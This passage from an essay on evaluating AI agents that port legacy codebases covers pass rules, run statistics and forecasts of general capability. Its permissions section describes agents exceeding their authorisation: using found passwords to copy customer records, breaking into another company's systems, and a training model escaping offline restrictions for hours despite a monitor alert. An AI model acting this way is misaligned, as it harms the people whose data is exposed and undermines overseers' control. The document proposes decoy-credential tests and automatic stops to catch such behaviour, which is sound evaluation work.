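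The judge must also be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR writes that it did not change its conclusions in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. The insurer should not give the agent's supplier this right.

### Acting outside the permitted scope

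Suppose the agent finds a password for the live claims database in an old settings file and uses it to copy real claims for its tests. The port may be better as a result, and it may pass every test. The insurer should still fail the run, because the agent took customers' records without permission and nobody could safely leave it to work alone. If the judge only deducted points, a good enough port could make up for the breach.

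OpenAI applied a similar standard to a whole model. It dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after internal tests, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

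The same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Persistence helps an agent finish a long port, so a test that scores only the finished code could favour the model that OpenAI decided not to release.

A developer's own figures on whether a model stays within its authorisation are useful but not enough, because a model can evidently do well on one test of this and badly on another. OpenAI built such a test after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards,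 and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations.

The insurer's tester can build such a test into the port. They forbid the agent to use any password it finds, then leave the password to a decoy database in a settings file. Any login to the decoy is a violation. The logs must come from the network and the database rather than the agent.

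Attempts that the harness blocks should also count, because the next environment may not block them. In September, an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The insurer's harness should stop the agent automatically when an alert arrives.

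Some actions are hard to classify, such as downloading a free library that the instructions don't mention. The tester should list the permitted sites, accounts and folders before the run and tell the agent to treat everything else as forbidden. If the list is ambiguous about an action, the judge should report the action without failing the run, and the tester should correct the list before the next run.

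### One success, half or nearly all

"The agent can port this system" may mean that it succeeded once in many attempts, that it succeeds about half the time, or that it almost never fails. Ten independent runs would probably turn out very differently under each of these claims.

| True success rate per run | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Almost 0% |
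| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A published average often doesn't show how reliably an agent can do a particular job. OpenAI's company report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents working without help completed 35 percent of research tasks of four to eight hours. The agents could succeed every time on 35 percent of the tasks and never on the rest, or they could have a 35 percent chance on every task. An owner with one job needs to know which is true, and can find out only by running that job repeatedly. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing certain kinds of code.

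Suppose the insurer runs the port ten times and seven runs pass. The observed success rate is 70 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. If the true rate were at the lower end, seven or more runs would pass only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were at the upper end, seven or fewer would pass only 2.5 percent of the time. The result rules out an agent that succeeds one time in five, but the agent could still fail more often than it succeeds.

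| Successes in ten runs | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 9 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

Even ten successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent nearly always succeeds, because the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. This figure uses the exact formula because the 3/n approximation is less accurate for so few runs. It would take 59 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. At about $123,000 per port, the estimate based on Bun's costs, ten runs would cost $1.2 million and 59 would cost $7.3 million. These intervals apply only to the system, model, harness and instructions tested.

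An owner who needs only one port might tolerate nine failures if the judge can recognise the good one. The chance that an accepted port is good depends on the agent's reliability as well as the checks. Suppose the checks accept every good port and 5 percent of bad ones. If 70 percent of an agent's ports are good, 98 percent of the accepted ones will be good. If only 10 percent are good, the figure falls to 69 percent. So when an unreliable agent's port passes on the tenth attempt, it needs a new set of tests before the insurer uses it.

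### A sample pass rule

The rule below is for the insurer's port, which the AI carries out with no human contact. Its thresholds are illustrative, and owners of other systems should adjust them to suit the system and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Job | Two engineers, working separately, confirm that nothing in the build depends on the old stack |
| Behaviour | The release build passes every valid hidden test and matches the old system on 100,000 new random claims |
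| Review | Maintainers' acceptance rate for 100 random parts is no more than 10 points below their rate for 100 human-written parts, and they find no fault that changes a payment |
| Permissions | The logs show no cheating and no action or attempt outside the written scope |
| Reliability | At least nine of ten planned runs meet all the requirements above |

The review requirement allows a 10-point margin because samples vary. Even if maintainers would accept 68 percent of both kinds of code in the long run, the agent would miss this threshold by chance about 6 percent of the time. At least nine of the ten runs must succeed to put the whole interval above 50 percent and support the claim that the agent succeeds more often than not. An agent with a true success rate of 50 percent would succeed at least nine times in only about 1 percent of such tests, while one with a rate of 90 percent would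 do so in 74 percent. If the insurer only wants to know whether it can use the port it has, the first four checks are enough.

A stricter rule makes sense if nobody will check the agent's later ports. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs could still have a true success rate of 55 percent, which is far too low for unsupervised work on payments. The insurer could require 59 runs without a failure, perhaps on smaller systems to save money, and could also add agents to verify the work. It might wait to give a final verdict until the new system has been through a year-end, since users found 19 regressions in Bun that over a million checks had missed.

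The case for a looser rule is that people rarely get everything right in one attempt either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes they reviewed, and developers normally revise their work after comments. If the insurer's own engineers would need 6,000 hours for the port, an agent's version that needs 200 hours of repair saves most of that work. The insurer could allow one round of written comments and accept the port if the agent fixes every fault they mention. The judge would then have to record the comments as an intervention and report the result as a pass with human review, which does not support a claim of unsupervised work.

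The permissions requirement should stay the same under either rule, because engineers can repair a badly written routine in an afternoon but can't take back customer records that the agent has sent to an outside service.

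## What a pass would show about general capability

If the port meets every requirement in the pass rule, the insurer has a working system and good reason to let the same agent port similar ones. Greg Burnham, interviewed by Epoch AI, recommends reading any benchmark this narrowly: unless it cheated, a model that solves the benchmark can do tasks like the ones in it. Some people would also take the result as a sign of general capability, meaning that the AI could do, without help, most of the intellectual work that takes skilled professionals weeks, in fields such as law and management as well as software. Whether a whole-codebase test supports that broader conclusion depends on what the agent needed in order to pass.

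### The argument on each side

A pass would arguably show general capability because the agent has to plan weeks ahead, work out what unexplained code is for, learn the system as it goes, choose between conflicting aims, and notice when it is wrong. A lawyer preparing a long trial or a manager merging two departments needs the same abilities, and an agent that has them is unlikely to have them only for code.

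The case against treating a pass as evidence of general capability is that software has features most other work lacks. An agent can run a program and often learn within seconds whether it works, while a manager may wait a year to find out whether a merger helped. Training data also contains a lot of code, and developers can train models on coding tasks that a computer checks automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, such training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Finally, thousands of agents can divide a codebase among themselves. An agent could pass with the help of these features and then fail at work that lacks them.

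### How the four jobs differ

| Job | What the agent can check its work against | How well the work divides | What the agent must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | The original, for nearly everything | Well, once the agents share a set of rules | Which inputs to compare, and when to stop |
| Changed trade-off | The original for some behaviour, the owner's limits for the rest | Badly, since code everywhere may rely on the old design | What to give up |
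| New functionality | The original, for old functions only | Partly, since later releases build on earlier ones | What users expect but did not ask for |
| Removing debt | The original for behaviour, nothing for structure | Well for finding copies, badly for deciding which differences matter | Which oddities have a purpose |

A port needs less planning than its size suggests if a few early decisions determine how most of the work is done. In Bun's port, for example, the agents worked from one guide and Sumner made the main decisions. A port also requires less understanding of what the code is for than removing technical debt or adding functions does, because the agent can keep oddities such as the two-day hold.

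It is harder to show, for any of the four, that the agent learned during the job, because it can search the code again instead of remembering it. The tester can check whether the agent repeats in the second week a mistake it corrected in the first. Judgement between conflicting aims matters most when the owner changes a trade-off, but whoever writes a detailed list of pass lines has already made much of that judgement.

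All four jobs require the agent to notice its own errors, which is probably the most general of these abilities. A port makes this easier because the old system can supply the right answer for any input. In FeatureArc, agents added new functions and rarely noticed earlier failures.

The strength of the training-data objection depends more on the codebase than on the task. The objection is strong for a popular Python library and weaker for the insurer's private code, especially if part of that code is in an unusual language.

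Porting a codebase to a new language is among the hardest tasks in the benchmarks, but success at it may provide the least evidence of judgement. A test can be very hard without being broad. Burnham gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory over Garry Kasparov was not a sign that general AI was near.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose that before the test, a judge gives an agent a 20 percent chance of having broad ability, or odds of 1 to 4. If a broadly capable agent would pass 60 percent of the time and a narrow one 20 percent, a pass is three times as likely from a broad agent, so it triples the odds to 3 to 4. That is a probability of about 43 percent, so the agent is still more likely to be narrow than broad.

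The result depends heavily on the test. The pass rates below are invented, except the best-of-ten rates, which follow from the first row if the runs are independent.

| Test | Broad agent passes | Narrow agent passes | Chance of broad ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned run | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Best of ten such runs | 99.99% | 89% | 22% | Almost 0% |
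| Port with a list of failing tests | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| Private code, vague request, no test results | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| The same, with a much stricter pass rule | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |

A design raises the ratio if it makes a pass much harder for a narrow agent but only slightly harder for a broad one. Private code does this by removing the advantage of memorization. An unfamiliar language, a request that leaves the design open and a ban on human answers should help too. Stricter scoring may not, because it can reduce both agents' chances of passing by the same factor, as in the last row.

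A second pass would triple the odds again, to 9 to 4 or 69 percent, only if a narrow agent that passed the first test were no more likely than other narrow agents to pass the second. That is implausible if both tests are ports, but more plausible if the second is to reorganise the insurer's complaints department. Burnham similarly suggests keeping one hidden benchmark of routine office tasks and another of video games, then seeing whether models improve on both at the same time.

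### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is a common way to express how much work an AI can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first measure or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then run a model six times on each task and fit a curve to its success rate. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

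where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and b at 1, the model completes half of 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of 3-hour tasks. The curve also gives 98 percent for tasks of about 15 minutes, but METR doesn't have enough tasks to support estimates at such high reliability.

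The horizon measures task difficulty, so the insurer can't use it as the length of time an agent can work unattended. It is also closer to the time a newly hired engineer would need than to the time needed by someone who knows the system. The estimate depends on the curve fitted to the results. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

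METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, about 230 in total and none longer than 30 hours. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models still do worse at judgement than at coding.

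### Why large software projects strain the measure

If the insurer's port would take engineers 6,000 hours, it is 200 times as long as the longest task in METR's earlier set. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 6,000-hour one requires about eight and a half doublings. That would take 4.6 years at the 196-day doubling time METR (2026) found for its full series of models, or just under three years at the four-month doubling time Newsroom America gives. But agents guided by a person have already finished a port of about this size, if Sumner is right that Bun's port would have taken three engineers one year.

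A successful port may show less long-range planning than its length suggests, because large projects are often collections of shorter ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a 2026 post by a METR researcher, argues that several people can hardly share a one-hour debugging task, but a team can usually divide a month of work. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, and the same reasoning may apply to translating 1,000 similar files.

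But if most long projects divide in this way, an AI might not need to plan for a year to do a year's work. The post suggests that agents able to do 80-hour tasks consistently might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. It adds that this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take a person two months. The tester should therefore record who divided the insurer's port. If the agent did, the pass is evidence of planning that could be useful elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence if an engineer supplied the list of parts.

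### Coder milestones in forecasts

Forecasters use coding milestones to estimate when AI might greatly speed up AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. By this definition, the company could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI has to program experiments but doesn't have to choose which ones to run.

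Two of the obstacles they list on the way closely resemble a whole-codebase test. To clear the first, an AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time at month-long jobs that change more than 20,000 lines in codebases of over 500,000 lines, given clear instructions and tests. To clear the second, it has to do the same from a vague description with no tests supplied. A pass on the insurer's port would come close to the first. Repeated passes at building new functionality from a vague request would be better evidence on the second.

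After a pass, several obstacles would remain, such as handling interacting projects, specialising in AI development, and reaching the required speed and cost. At the 2024 rate of progress, the median estimates of the time needed to overcome them add up to about 11 months for Jurkovic, 16 for Lifland and 33 for two professional forecasters. Adding medians gives only a rough total, and the estimates date from April 2025.

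Lifland's two models originally gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, then 2029 and 2030 after a revision in May 2025. Later forecasts by the AI Futures Project use the term "automated coder", roughly an AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding. When one will arrive is extremely uncertain. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that the date in the project's model can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on how quickly each further doubling of the time horizon is assumed to get easier. An unaided pass on a 6,000-hour job would support the earlier dates, provided the agent had divided the work itself.

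Automating AI research also requires good judgement about what to study. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated the budget up to which an agent gives better value than a person. For six models, this was between $0 and $3,300. The human figures are rough, and the test did not include the newest models.

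Better coding could still speed up research that people direct. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A pass would therefore be stronger evidence that AI will speed up research than that it will do research without people. The Planned Obsolescence post put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10 percent, and considered it much more likely within three to five years.

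### Ten thousand lines without a bug

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a much smaller coding milestone as part of a public bet on general AI. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) define it as reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language specification or from conversations with a non-expert. Joining existing libraries together doesn't count. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a later bet between Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that includes the same task. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

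Agents can already write working programs of over 10,000 lines, since Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a zip program that long in SWE-AGI and it passed every test. But one success doesn't show that agents can do this reliably, and passing tests doesn't prove that code has no bugs. GPT-5.3-Codex did the same task in about an eighth as many lines, so the length of Claude's program may reflect wordy code rather than a difficult task.

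For most programs of this size, nobody can confirm that the code is literally bug-free. The Manifold prediction market question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* instead requires that the AI make no more bugs than a person would. Traders gave this an 80 percent chance in July 2025. In September 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed 95 percent for a question on bug-free code before 2030. LordNPython (2023) had asked about programs of 50,000 lines in another Metaculus question, *When will a free and public AI be able to write working*, but it ended without a valid answer.

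Milestones based on a whole job have been harder to reach. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* required an AI to go through a new graduate's full routine, including discussing requirements with managers, and it resolved to "no" in January 2026. Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line* required about 95 percent reliability across common languages with no reruns. Traders gave that a 30 percent chance of happening before 2026. Both questions are closer to the whole-codebase test than Marcus's item, because they concern reliable work on existing code.

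### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics can point to measured gaps between fields. In its January note, METR reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Horizons have grown at similar rates in other fields, so the gaps may be delays rather than permanent limits. But a gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, which would matter a great deal when planning for the next few years.

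Even within software, tests may overstate agents' ability. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores METR's tasks, no other agents take part, few of the tasks limit resources, and few penalize mistakes. The insurer's port has some of the same features, since the agent works on a copy and can restore it after an error. An agent that ran the live switch to the new system would face consequences it couldn't undo.

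Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with data on AI use inside Google and OpenAI. After adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, he puts the horizon for real work at 80 percent success at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He notes that experts may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but even the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI.

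The argument from data efficiency is more fundamental. Models learn from far more code than any engineer could read in a lifetime, while a person can often learn a new idea from one example. If an agent's skill depends on having that much code to learn from, the skill should weaken where examples are scarce, and long real-world jobs keep producing situations that nobody has recorded. On this view, a model can pass a test on legacy code because so much of that code resembles other code.

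An agent that is fast and cheap to run can make up for inefficient learning by trying a thousand approaches where a person tries three. This works for the insurer's port, where each attempt costs little and can be checked against the old system. It works much less well for a trial or a department merger, which allow only one attempt. A tester can measure how efficiently the agent learns by choosing a system written partly in an in-house language, providing a short manual and a few example programs, and counting the attempts the agent needs before it stops making basic errors.

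The missing feedback in other fields is a better reason for doubt than the number of steps in a long job. Marcus bases the argument about steps on a quote from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, that a 1 percent error rate compounds over 5,000 steps. But errors compound only when the agent doesn't find them, and the agents that ported Bun fixed thousands while producing a working program.

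### What a failure would mean

With the pass rates from the first row of the probability table, a failure lowers the chance of broad ability from 20 to 11 percent. Under the strictest rule, the chance falls only to 19 percent, because almost every agent would fail. A surgeon or a judge would fail too, and few software engineers could port 400,000 lines alone. A fair failure refutes the claim that the agent could do this job unsupervised, at least in that run, but it is much weaker evidence against the agent's general ability.

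The reason for a failure is more informative than the failure itself. If the port has one wrong date format, the agent may have nearly everything the job requires. A small budget, a weak harness or a faulty hidden test could also have caused the failure. It would be more worrying if the agent stopped early with most functions missing, and did so again with a larger budget and a different harness. Misjudging how much work remains would hurt its performance in any profession. The tester can also restart the run from a saved copy with a single hint. If the agent then succeeds, the hint shows roughly what it lacked.

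Negative results also go out of date quickly. The first full rebuild in ProgramBench came within a week of a study in which no model had managed one. Any claim that AI can't maintain legacy code should therefore name the model and the date.

A failure also would not show that the effects on software work will be small. In the same Epoch AI interview, Tom Adamczewski says he thinks AI could have a huge impact on the economy before it can do nearly everything people do. An agent that fails the insurer's no-contact test might finish the port if an engineer could answer its questions, and still save most of the cost.
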